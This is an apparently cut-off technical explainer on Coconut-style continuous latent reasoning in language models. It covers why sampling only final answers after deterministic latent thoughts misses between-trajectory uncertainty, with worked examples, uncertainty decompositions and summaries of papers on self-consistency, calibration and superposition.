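# Sampling Only Final Answers After Deterministic Latent Reasoning in Coconut-Style Models

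## How a Coconut-style model reaches an answer and where chance can enter

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, a method for training a language model to do its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. Given a question, a Coconut model computes a short series of vectors and goes back to text only for the answer. It computes the vectors without any random choice, so every run on the same question repeats the same reasoning, and only the last few tokens can differ. This is a problem for people who gauge how far to trust a model by running it several times on one question and checking whether the answers agree. Most experiments on the problem use small models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters up to about 4 billion, and most use school arithmetic,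 so the numbers may not carry over to large systems.

### Sampling in an ordinary language model

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. For each position in the text it computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers. To get the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell = W h_t$ into probabilities:

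$$p(x_{t+1}=v \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(\ell_u/\tau)}$$

The user sets the temperature, $\tau$. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives 87%, 12% and 2%, and raising it to 2 gives 51%, 31% and 19%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and makes no random choice. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

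When a model reasons in text, this procedure produces each token of the reasoning. Hao and colleagues give a typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems with 1,319 test questions. John cuts his grass to 2 inches. It grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay in a year? The reference solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 / 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 / 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 100 × 3 = 300 dollars.

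A model that samples its text chain of thought might write exactly that. On another run it might draw an unlucky token early on, treat the cut as monthly, and arrive at 1,200. Each token becomes input for everything after it, so one draw can send the remaining steps somewhere else. For a question $x$, a chain $r$ and an answer $a$, the probability of the whole output is a product over all the draws:

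$$p(r, a \mid x) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \cdot p(a \mid x, r)$$

A text model is also deterministic under greedy decoding. But raising its sampling temperature produces other lines of reasoning, each with a probability under the model, and Coconut-style latent reasoning has no equivalent setting.

### The same question in Coconut

Coconut changes what happens between the question and the answer. On the lawn question, a run goes like this:

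1. The question goes in as ordinary tokens. The software running the model adds a special start marker directly after it, so the model never has to decide to begin.
2. The model computes the last hidden state at the marker's position. An ordinary model would now turn that vector into logits and pick a token. Coconut skips this and puts the vector itself into the next input slot, where a token's embedding (the vector that normally represents a token) would otherwise go. This vector is the first continuous thought.
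3. The model runs again on the longer sequence. The new last hidden state is the second continuous thought, and it goes into the following slot. The loop continues until there are six.
4. The software adds an end marker after the sixth thought.
5. The model returns to ordinary decoding and produces the answer in tokens, here "300" if all went well.

The full series of thoughts for one question is its latent trajectory. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, write the loop compactly as

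$$s_i = f_\theta(X, s_{<i}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, T$$

where $X$ is the question, $s_i$ the $i$-th thought and $f_\theta$ one pass through the trained network. There is no noise term in it. The vectors have already gone through the network's final normalisation layer, which keeps them from growing too large to serve as inputs.

Hao and colleagues fixed the number of latent thoughts for convenience, after finding that using a small classifier to determine when to stop worked about equally well. The number is six for arithmetic because training replaces written steps with latent thoughts in three stages, using two thoughts per step.

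### How training replaces written steps

Training starts with ordinary worked solutions. In the initial stage, the model learns to write all four steps of the lawn solution and then the answer. In the next stage, two thoughts replace the first step, and the model has to write the remaining three. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and then six replace the first three. By the end of training, the model writes only the answer after the thoughts. When Wang and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-2, they made six passes over the data in the initial stage and three in each of the three later stages.

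At every stage, the loss is the usual negative log-probability of the correct next token, computed only on the text that remains after the thoughts. The question is excluded because it is an input. The thoughts are excluded because the data contain only written steps, and nobody knows what the right vector for a step such as "4 − 2 = 2" would be. Training still adjusts how the model produces the thoughts, because each thought is a differentiable function of the ones before it and gradients from the loss on the later text pass back through the whole series. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective encourages each thought to help predict what comes next, rather than to compress the step it replaced.

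The gradual schedule was necessary. Models that used latent thoughts but were trained only on questions and answers did no better than models with no reasoning. Adding three thoughts per step instead of two made training unstable, and the loss rose sharply at the final change of stage.

In 2024, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K math problems with GPT-2, nearly ten points below the same model reasoning in text. It scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a synthetic logic task that requires finding a path through a graph, and beat text reasoning there. Later training methods have closed most of the arithmetic gap for models of this size.

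One of those methods, *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), keeps the loop of six thoughts but drops the staged training schedule. A single model learns to write out the reasoning as a teacher and to reason in latent thoughts as a student. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at the token just before the answer. With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for text reasoning.

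PCCoT, introduced in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration* (Wu, Teng and Tu, 2025), computes the thoughts in parallel to save time. It starts with 24 placeholder positions and updates them all at once, in a first pass and then three more rounds. In each of these rounds, every position takes as input the hidden state that the position to its left had in the previous round. The vectors do not converge over the rounds, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. But the starting values and the number of rounds are fixed, so a question still leads to one set of vectors, as in Coconut and CODI.

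### Why projecting a thought onto words gives nothing to sample from

A continuous thought has the same shape as any other last hidden state, so a researcher can multiply it by $W$, apply the softmax and see which tokens are most probable. Hao and colleagues did this for a problem whose solution is 3 × 3 × 60. The most probable tokens for the first thought included "180" and "9", the results of 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, either of which can be computed first.

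Such a readout plays no part in the computation. The next step receives the whole vector, so sampling a token from the readout, as if it were a probability distribution over two routes, doesn't affect what the model computes next. (Whether one thought holds several routes at once is a separate and disputed question.) Drawing "9" and feeding its embedding back in place of the thought would affect the computation, but that would be a different model, running on inputs that never appeared in those positions during training.

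A text model's 70% probability for a token is meaningful because the training loss penalized probabilities that did not match the data. Coconut-style training applied no such loss to the projection at latent positions. Hao and colleagues state that the next-token distribution is "not defined" in latent mode and that the softmax is available there only for probing. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a latent model therefore has no built-in way to generate alternative trajectories, and no step-by-step likelihoods for ranking them if someone generates them by other means.

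Even so, Shen and colleagues found that when CODI answered correctly, the correct intermediate results appeared among the top five projected tokens in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate step and 75.0% of those with three. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, ran the same kind of probe on control models. One control had Coconut's staged training but no loop, and used learned placeholder tokens in place of the thoughts. Its projections matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A readable projection is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons through those tokens, let alone that their probabilities describe the paths it might have taken.

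### Where randomness can and cannot enter

With the lawn question, the two kinds of model compare as follows when the user samples at a temperature above zero.

| Point in the run | Text chain of thought | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Given | Given |
| Start of reasoning | No separate choice | Marker added automatically |
| From "4 − 2 = 2" to "100 × 3 = 300" | A random draw at every token | Six vectors, no draw |
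| End of reasoning | Depends on the tokens drawn | Marker added after the sixth thought |
| The answer, "300" or otherwise | A random draw at every token | A random draw at every token |

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a general notation that separates the two places where chance can enter. Each latent state is a function of the question, the earlier states and a noise term $\epsilon_t$. The answer is a function of the question, the states and another noise term $\epsilon_y$. A standard Coconut run has only $\epsilon_y$. Wang and colleagues likewise note that answers sampled during answer generation all come from an identical trajectory. Drawing several answers this way is answer-only sampling. Trajectory sampling produces different trajectories and reads an answer from each. It requires adding randomness that the model does not have, for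 instance by leaving dropout on or adding noise to the vectors.

*GTS* (2026), a paper about learning to sample latent thoughts, compares a GPT-2 that reasons in text with a six-thought Coconut model built on the same GPT-2, using 32 reasoning samples per question. The text model can sample tokens at temperature 1.0. The Coconut model has no temperature to set during its reasoning, so its variation has to come from dropout, which randomly switches off units inside the network.

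The missing randomness also affects reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs a model several times on one question and rewards each run by how much better it did than the group's average. Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, observes that repeated Coconut runs produce identical trajectories, so the differences from the average are zero and the model stops learning. This is a little too strong as a general claim, since Jung specifies in the derivation that the answers are identical under low-temperature decoding. At a higher temperature, some answers would differ and some learning signal would remain, but it would reward or punish different answers to the same thoughts.

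On arithmetic problems, a good part of what decides the answer is computed in the latent thoughts, which are deterministic. When Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts from their GPT-2 models, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. On ProsQA, Coconut's accuracy barely changed, going from 98.0% to 97.8%. The models were trained with thoughts, so part of the arithmetic drop may come from running them in a condition they weren't trained for. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a milder test. When they set one thought at a time to zero, several models changed their answer on 10 to 20% of GSM8K questions or more, against mostly under 10% on a commonsense benchmark.

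### What the usual measures assume

Self-consistency means sampling several lines of reasoning and returning the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes the procedure as sampling a diverse set of reasoning paths and then marginalising them out. In symbols, the vote approximates

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

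Agreement between chains counts as evidence because an error in one chain need not recur in the next, while several sound chains can reach the same number. In a Coconut model the sum has a single term, because the question $x$ fixes the trajectory $z(x)$, and $p(a \mid x)$ is just $p(a \mid x, z(x))$. If the six vectors for the lawn question lead to 1,200, every vote comes from those six vectors. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they call CODI "fully deterministic" and list self-consistency among the things that the randomness of text reasoning makes possible.

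Semantic entropy measures how spread out the sampled answers are after grouping the ones that mean the same thing. With $p(c)$ for the share of samples in group $c$, it is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Suppose ten samples on the lawn question give "300" five times, "$300" twice and "1200" three times. The first two strings mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). If all ten samples had the same meaning, the entropy would be zero. People use low entropy as a sign that a model is sure of its answer. This is reasonable for a text model, because the reasoning can vary between samples and lead to different answers. Ten answers sampled from one latent trajectory all follow the same reasoning, so zero entropy means that the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer given those particular vectors. The entropy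 would still be zero even if slightly different vectors would have led to a different answer.

Coverage, also known as pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. You and colleagues define it over a set of questions $D$, with $a^{(n)}$ for the $n$-th sampled answer and $a^*$ for the correct one:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{I}\{\exists\, n \le N : a^{(n)} = a^*\}$$

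Coverage does not depend on whether the samples agree, so using it requires no assumption about how the model reasoned in each one. It requires the correct answers, which limits it to benchmarks. It is also a lenient measure, because one correct sample is enough. On the lawn question, nine answers of 1,200 and one correct answer of 300 count as a success.

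## Drawing several answers from one trajectory: the procedure and what it measures

Answer-only sampling is the simplest way to get several answers out of a Coconut-style model, because it requires no change to the model. On the lawn question it goes like this:

1. The model reads the question and computes its six thoughts, and the software adds the end marker.
2. The software saves the logits for the first answer token and the key-value cache, a store of what the attention layers have computed for every position so far.
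3. Starting from copies of that saved state, the model samples N answers at a stated temperature.
4. The user puts the answers into one format. GPT-2 versions of Coconut write "###" before the number, and "$1,200", "1200" and "1200.00" should all count as the same answer.
5. The user counts how often each answer occurs.

The share of samples that give each answer estimates $p(a \mid x, z(x))$, the answer distribution for that one trajectory. The user can compute a vote, an entropy or coverage from these shares.

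Suppose an answer takes four tokens, including the "###" and the end-of-text token. The model needs seven passes to get from the question to the probabilities for the first answer token, and three more to finish the answer. Drawing 100 answers from one saved state therefore takes 7 + 3 × 100 = 307 passes, compared with 1,000 for 100 full runs that would all compute the same thoughts. If every answer had its own trajectory, the runs could share only the pass over the question, and the total would be 901. Reusing the saved state saves less time than these counts suggest, because a GPU can process 100 runs in parallel.

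A reported result should state the temperature, because entropy depends on it. The three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0 has an entropy of 1.20 bits at temperature 1 and 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5. (Entropy in bits uses base-2 logarithms, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.) The same model with the same thoughts can therefore look nearly twice as uncertain at one temperature as at another.

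### When the logits make sampling unnecessary

If the answer is a single token, the model has already computed the whole distribution by the end of step 2. The softmax of the saved logits is $p(a \mid x, z(x))$, and sampling only gives a noisy estimate of it. If an answer has a probability of 70%, the standard error of its sampled frequency is about 14 percentage points for ten samples and 5 points for a hundred. An answer with a probability of 1% does not appear in a hundred samples 37% of the time.

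For an answer of several tokens, the probability is a product over the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$p(a \mid x, z) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(a_j \mid x, z, a_{<j})$$

A program can follow the most probable first tokens, then the most probable second tokens after each of those, and stop when the unexplored answers have a negligible total probability. This is often practical for school arithmetic, where answers are short numbers. Sampling is more useful for long answers, which have too many variants to list.

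Scoring one known answer is easier still. The user appends its tokens to the saved state and reads the probability the model gives each one. *GTS* does this for the first token of the correct answer to measure how changing the trajectory affects the model's confidence in that answer. However, the first token does not always identify the answer. If a tokeniser splits "1200" into "12" and "00", then 1,200 and 12 can start with the same token.

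A user who knows the probability $p$ of the correct answer can also compute expected coverage without sampling. The chance that at least one of $N$ samples is correct is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at only 1% and $N$ at 100, the chance is 63%.

### Why a vote adds little

As the number of samples grows, the share of each answer approaches its probability, so the vote is increasingly likely to pick the answer with the highest $p(a \mid x, z(x))$. For one-token answers at any temperature above zero, this is the token with the largest logit, which greedy decoding picks without sampling. A vote over a few samples can differ from greedy decoding only by chance. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, a majority of eleven samples will favour the less probable one 37% of the time.

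When an answer is longer than one token, greedy decoding and a vote over many samples can return different answers, because greedy decoding commits to one token at a time. For example, a model that writes numbers digit by digit might start with "1" 40% of the time and then always write "8". The other 60% of the time, it starts with "2" and continues with "0", "4" or "5" with probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%. Greedy decoding returns 20, which has a total probability of 21%, while the vote returns 18, which has a probability of 40%. Lowering the temperature makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.25, 20 comes up about 34% of the time and 18 only 16%, so the vote also returns 20.

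Formatting can have a similar effect. If the model gives 45% to "1200", 30% to "300" and 25% to "$300", greedy decoding returns 1200, while a vote after normalisation returns 300, which has a combined 55%. In both cases the vote corrects for how the model writes its answer, but not for a mistake in the thoughts, which all the votes share.

In text reasoning, a vote can combine answers from separately sampled chains, not just several answers from one trajectory. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* reports clear gains over greedy decoding from this kind of voting for LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B, two large Google models.

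### A direct test with 100 answers per question

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran answer-only sampling on four latent reasoning methods. For each GSM8K question, each model did all its reasoning in latent thoughts and then sampled its final answer 100 times. The Coconut model used an improved training schedule that kept examples from earlier stages in later ones. SIM-CoT is CODI with an extra loss that requires each thought to be decodable into the written step it represents. CoLaR trains its thoughts to match averages over several tokens of the written reasoning.

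| Base model | Method | Distinct answers in 100, mean (median) | Greedy accuracy | Majority vote | Coverage at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut, improved | 15.8 (9) | 41.1% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 13.0 (6) | 43.6% | 42.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | 13.6 (7) | 42.2% | 43.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-2 | CoLaR | 3.2 (1) | 18.4% | 18.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut, improved | 10.0 (5) | 39.7% | 40.2% | 59.0% |
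| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 6.4 (2) | 55.4% | 55.6% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SIM-CoT | 7.5 (2) | 56.0% | 55.5% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CoLaR | 7.6 (2) | 25.5% | 25.7% | 33.2% |

The vote never changed accuracy by as much as two points, which is about what one would expect if it mostly reproduces the greedy answer. For the improved GPT-2 Coconut, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points from the greedy 41.06% that Cui and colleagues give in their text. Their table lists 34.09% for this model, which would make the vote look like a five-point gain, but that figure belongs to the original Coconut.

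More surprisingly, a single trajectory in the GPT-2 Coconut model led to almost 16 different answers on average, and to 91 on one question. So a fixed trajectory does not determine the answer, and on many questions answer-only sampling reveals plenty of uncertainty. But most of the extra answers are of little use in a vote. Coverage reaches 69% partly because a correct answer with a probability of a few per cent will usually turn up in 100 draws. Cui and colleagues similarly conclude that the added diversity does not concentrate probability on the correct answer.

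CoLaR with GPT-2 shows that samples can agree on a wrong answer. The median number of distinct answers per question was one, so all 100 samples agreed on at least half the questions, but the vote was right on only 18.4% of all questions. Even if the samples were unanimous on every question the vote got right, all 100 gave the same wrong answer on more than 30% of questions.

Cui and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 model that reasons in text. They decoded its first few steps deterministically, sampled the rest 100 times, and compared the results with Coconut samples drawn after the same number of latent steps. After five steps, the text model produced 1.4 distinct answers on average, compared with 15.8 for Coconut. The text model's coverage was 44.1%, and its vote was correct 43.6% of the time, the same as its ordinary accuracy. By that point a written solution usually contains the result,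 so the model mostly has to copy it.

The same procedure therefore measures different things in the two kinds of model. A text model's answer is almost fixed by the time it finishes reasoning, while the Coconut model's can still vary a good deal. The Coconut model's thoughts might keep several candidate answers available, or the model might be bad at turning a vector into a precise number, and the counts fit both explanations.

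*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLaT, a related design that can also produce different answers from one latent trajectory. PLaT computes a deterministic series of vectors and trains a separate decoder to write text from each one. In one example, the decoder's most probable output for a vector was −10, while a randomly sampled output for the same vector was 10, the correct answer. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, PLaT's accuracy on GSM8K was 36.2% with one sample, and its coverage was 80.6% with 128 samples, although the latent trajectory for each problem stayed the same.

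### Splitting the uncertainty in two

To say what answer-only sampling leaves out, it helps to imagine a model that can reason along different trajectories on different runs. The total uncertainty about its answer then has two parts:

$$H(A \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(A \mid x, Z)\big] + I(A; Z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a fixed question, $A$ is the final answer, and $Z$ is the trajectory, which varies from run to run. $H(A \mid x)$ is the entropy of the answers pooled across all runs. $H(A \mid x, Z)$ is the entropy that remains once the trajectory is known, and $\mathbb{E}_Z$ averages it over trajectories, weighted by how often each occurs. This average is the within-trajectory uncertainty. The mutual information $I(A; Z \mid x)$ is the between-trajectory uncertainty. It measures how much, on average, knowing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the answer, and it is zero if every trajectory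 leads to the same distribution of answers.

A GSM8K problem can serve as an example. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Suppose a model has three ways of going about this. Route 1 is sound, route 2 miscounts and sells ten eggs, and route 3 forgets the breakfast. The model also makes an occasional slip when it writes the answer. (The probabilities are invented.)

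| | How often | Answer 18 | Answer 20 | Answer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Route 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Route 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All runs together | 1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The bottom row is a weighted average. For 18, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.48. Its entropy is

$$-(0.48 \log_2 0.48 + 0.34 \log_2 0.34 + 0.18 \log_2 0.18) \approx 1.48 \text{ bits}$$

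Within any one route, the answers split 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The remaining 1.01 of the total 1.48 bits come from not knowing which route the model will take. Sampling answers from a single fixed route measures about a third of the total entropy.

The entropy is the same on all three routes, so it can't show whether the model took the sound one. If the model took route 3, about 90% of the samples are 24, and drawing more samples only makes the vote for 24 more secure. The correct answer, 18, never appears on that route, so coverage stays at zero for any N.

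In this example every route happens to match the average. In general, answer-only sampling measures the entropy at one trajectory, $H(A \mid x, Z = z)$, which can be above or below the average over trajectories. If route 1 always gave 18 and route 3 gave 20 or 24 with equal probability, the average would be 0.34 bits, but a user would measure 0 bits on route 1 and 1 bit on route 3. A single trajectory can even have higher entropy than all runs together. If the trajectory always leads to 18 in 95% of runs, and leads to 20 or 24 with equal probability in the other 5%, the total entropy is 0.34 bits, but a user who samples from one of the rare trajectories measures 1 bit. Estimating the two terms properly takes several trajectories and the answer distribution for each.

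How much uncertainty answer-only sampling misses also depends on whether the latent thoughts affect the answer. Cui and colleagues added noise to the latent representation after the reasoning had finished, using noise far larger than the vectors. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the original GPT-2 Coconut fell from 34.1% to 3.8%, but that of the 1-billion-parameter Llama version fell only from 37.0% to 20.6%. On ProsQA, the Llama version stayed at 99.4%. When a model answers correctly whatever its thoughts contain, varying them will reveal little uncertainty that answer-only sampling misses.

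### The objection that nothing is missing

A standard Coconut model has only one route for each question, so $Z$ is not random. The second term is then exactly zero, and $H(A \mid x)$ equals $H(A \mid x, z(x))$. Answer-only sampling draws from the complete distribution of what this model would do if someone ran it again and again on the question. On this view, nothing has gone missing. (The term would also be zero if a single trajectory summarised all three routes in the right proportions, but that is a claim about what the thoughts contain and needs its own evidence.)

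In October 2025, Wang, Vu and colleagues objected that such samples share one trajectory, while inference-time scaling needs diverse paths. They are right about scaling, but they did not claim that the samples misrepresent the model. Answer-only sampling or the logits are enough to show what a deployed model will output.

People usually run consistency checks to find out whether an answer is right. For this, it matters whether slightly different reasoning would have produced a different answer, which a model with one trajectory can't show by itself. Calling uncertainty "lost" therefore requires specifying a distribution over trajectories, which the model does not supply. There are at least three candidate distributions, and they may give different estimates of how much uncertainty is missing.

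**A text-reasoning model with the same backbone.** This comparison shows what a user gives up by choosing latent reasoning over text. Wang, Peng and colleagues trained several methods on the same base models and sampled 128 responses per GSM8K question at temperature 0.9. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with one sample, followed by coverage with 128.

| Base model | Text reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
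|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.3% → 86.3% | 32.9% → 66.2% | 40.2% → 69.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0% → 93.2% | 27.5% → 58.1% | 54.6% → 72.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9% → 96.7% | 28.4% → 75.9% | 57.2% → 83.2% |

They describe no noise in the thoughts of Coconut or CODI, so the temperature presumably affected only the answers. If so, the comparison is between sampling whole chains and sampling only answers. The clearest case is CODI on the 1-billion-parameter model, which beats text reasoning by almost five points on a single sample but trails it by 21 points after 128. Starting accuracy can't explain that gap. However, coverage doesn't measure entropy, and the text model has different weights because it was trained separately. Some of the gap may come from what each model learned, and that part would remain even if Coconut could sample its thoughts.

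**Uncertainty about the weights.** Training on a different sample of problems, or from another random seed, would have produced slightly different weights and so a different trajectory for the lawn question. If the answer changes from one plausible set of weights to the next, the training data did not determine it. One could measure this by training many models, but that takes a lot of compute. As a substitute, You and colleagues use dropout, where each random choice of units to switch off amounts to a slightly different network. They interpret the resulting spread as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited knowledge. In *GTS* and in the experiments of Wang, Vu and colleagues, dropout is active only during the latent steps, so the network that generates the answer stays the same. This isolates the effect of the trajectory but leaves out uncertainty about the weights at the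 answer stage.

Repeated test runs do not measure uncertainty about the weights either. Wang, Peng and colleagues report 66.19% ± 0.64 coverage for GPT-2 Coconut and note that the ± describes repeated sampling from one trained model. A second training run could differ by much more.

The measured uncertainty also depends on the dropout rate. *GTS* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the distribution over the first answer token moves from the one the undisturbed trajectory gives. The average divergence was 0.29 for GPT-2 reasoning in text at temperature 1. For Coconut on the same backbone, it was 0.05 with 10% dropout and 0.28 with 50%. The 10% result suggests that Coconut's answers hardly depend on variation in the reasoning, while the 50% result suggests that they depend on it about as much as a text model's do. A claim about how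 much uncertainty answer-only sampling misses therefore means little unless it includes the dropout rate and a reason for choosing it.

**Sensitivity to small disturbances.** Here the weights stay fixed and the user adds a little random noise to each thought. If the answer changes, it depended on details of the vectors that the noise disturbed. You et al. relate this noise to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. That link seems weak, because the user sets the size of the noise, and it is the same for a clear question and an ambiguous one. The spread of answers therefore shows how fragile the computation is at that noise level, which could still be a useful warning sign.

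You et al. tuned the noise level and the dropout rate to maximize coverage at 64 samples. This makes sense for finding correct answers, but there is no reason to expect the same settings to reflect the model's uncertainty accurately.

In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) use a model's sensitivity to noise as a measure of its confidence. They feed the model's hidden state back as its next input, add noise that fades over the steps, and let the model abstain if five such runs do not agree well enough. They test ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no Coconut training. Feeding hidden states back differs from how these models were trained even without the noise, so the results may not carry over to models that learned to reason this way.

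The text model is the natural reference for choosing between two kinds of system. Dropout or retraining is more suitable for checking whether the model has learned the task, and added noise is more suitable for checking whether its answer is brittle.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

The split between trajectory and answer also affects what a confidence score means. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities that people tend to treat as one. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer, $z$ for the reasoning and $\hat{y}$ for the answer produced, they are

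$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

CALIBER trains a text-reasoning model to output two probability estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates the chance that it will solve the question. After answering, it estimates the chance that this answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. For each question, the model produces N responses. The target for the early estimate is the fraction of these responses that are correct, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j c_j$, which is the same for all N. The target for the late estimate is 1 if the individual response is correct and 0 if not. Both estimates lose reward in proportion to their squared distance from the target, and a separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

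Finlay and colleagues compared this with training a single estimate, using the same reinforcement learning procedure throughout. Their main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy. On the mathematics benchmark BigMathDigits, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER had a calibration error 52.5% lower than the best single-estimate method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. It also had the lowest calibration error on two question-answering benchmarks outside the training data, GPQA and TriviaQA. So keeping the two probabilities separate improves calibration, at least for models that reason in text.

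In a Coconut model, the question determines the thoughts, so $P(c = 1 \mid x)$ and $P(c = 1 \mid x, z(x))$ are the same number. Giving the thoughts to a predictor that reads only the question may still help it, because it has not done the computation that produces them. The average over a group of responses, which CALIBER uses as the target for the early estimate, would reflect variation in the answers but none in the reasoning.

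The duck example shows how large the difference can be. If 18 is correct, a text model that takes all three routes has a 48% chance of solving the problem. A Coconut model has a 90% chance if it is fixed on route 1, 10% on route 2 and 0% on route 3. Agreement among samples would not reveal these differences, because the Coconut model's most common answer would account for about 90% of its samples on every route, including the two where that answer is wrong. The text model's most common answer would account for 48%.

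## Whether one continuous thought already holds several lines of reasoning

The duck example assumed that the Coconut model could follow only one of the three routes. But a continuous thought is a vector of hundreds of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and it might carry all three routes at once, which researchers call superposition. How much answer-only sampling misses depends on whether this happens.

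If the thoughts carry the three routes in the right proportions and the model averages over them when it answers, one trajectory gives the same answer distribution as all runs together, so answer-only sampling measures the full 1.48 bits. If the thoughts carry only one route, answer-only sampling can't reach the others unless something changes the trajectory. If the model works out its answer directly from the question, without using its thoughts, trajectory sampling recovers almost nothing.

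Instead of averaging several routes, a model could compare them and drop the bad ones before answering, as a search algorithm does. All its samples might then be 18, and the low entropy would be justified because the model would have ruled out 20 and 24. So evidence that a thought holds several routes doesn't by itself show that the spread of sampled answers reflects them.

### Coconut's search tree

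Hao and colleagues used ProsQA to make the original case for superposition. A ProsQA question lists statements about invented categories, such as "every shumpus is a yumpus", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The statements form the graph that the model has to search.

Coconut's training stages teach the model to continue in words after different numbers of continuous thoughts, so Hao and colleagues could probe the latent reasoning by cutting it short and having the model write the next step. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell each category and interpreted the product as the model's estimate of how promising that branch is.

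In one example, Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After the first thought, the highest probability was 0.33, for lempus, a wrong branch. After the second, the model assigned 0.87 to rorpus, which lies beyond grimpus. A text model decoding greedily would have written "lempus" and had to continue from there. Across the test set, probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches to the same depth before going deeper.

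The example shows that the first thought had not committed the model to lempus, but a value of 0.33 only means that the next word was still uncertain. Before a text model writes its first step, its probabilities are also spread over several tokens, and all of them come from one hidden state. The probe could give the same values whether the thought contained separate partial results for four branches or just a rough summary of the question, with the rest of the work still to do.

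Hao and colleagues' control models also raise doubts about how much the tree matters. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0%. A model with the same staged training but a learned pause token in place of each thought scored 96.6%, and another with no thoughts scored 95.5%. The thoughts clearly helped on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 24.1% with pause tokens and 21.6% without thoughts. For arithmetic, however, Hao and colleagues show no comparable search tree, only readouts such as the "180" and "9" described earlier.

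*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can work out which points of a graph are reachable from a given start, using as many continuous thoughts as the graph's diameter (the longest distance between two points). In the construction, each thought is a superposition of search paths, and the model extends all of them in one step. In experiments, a two-layer model of this kind outperformed a 12-layer model that reasoned in text. These results show that a transformer can search in superposition, but not that a pretrained GPT-2 learns to do so from Coconut's training.

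### When one pass equals many sampled chains

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, give the most precise account of when one continuous pass can replace repeated sampling. Their method, CoT2, builds a thought differently from Coconut. At each step the model computes a probability $\alpha_{t,j}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and the next input is the average of the token embeddings $e_j$, weighted by those probabilities:

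$$z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, e_j$$

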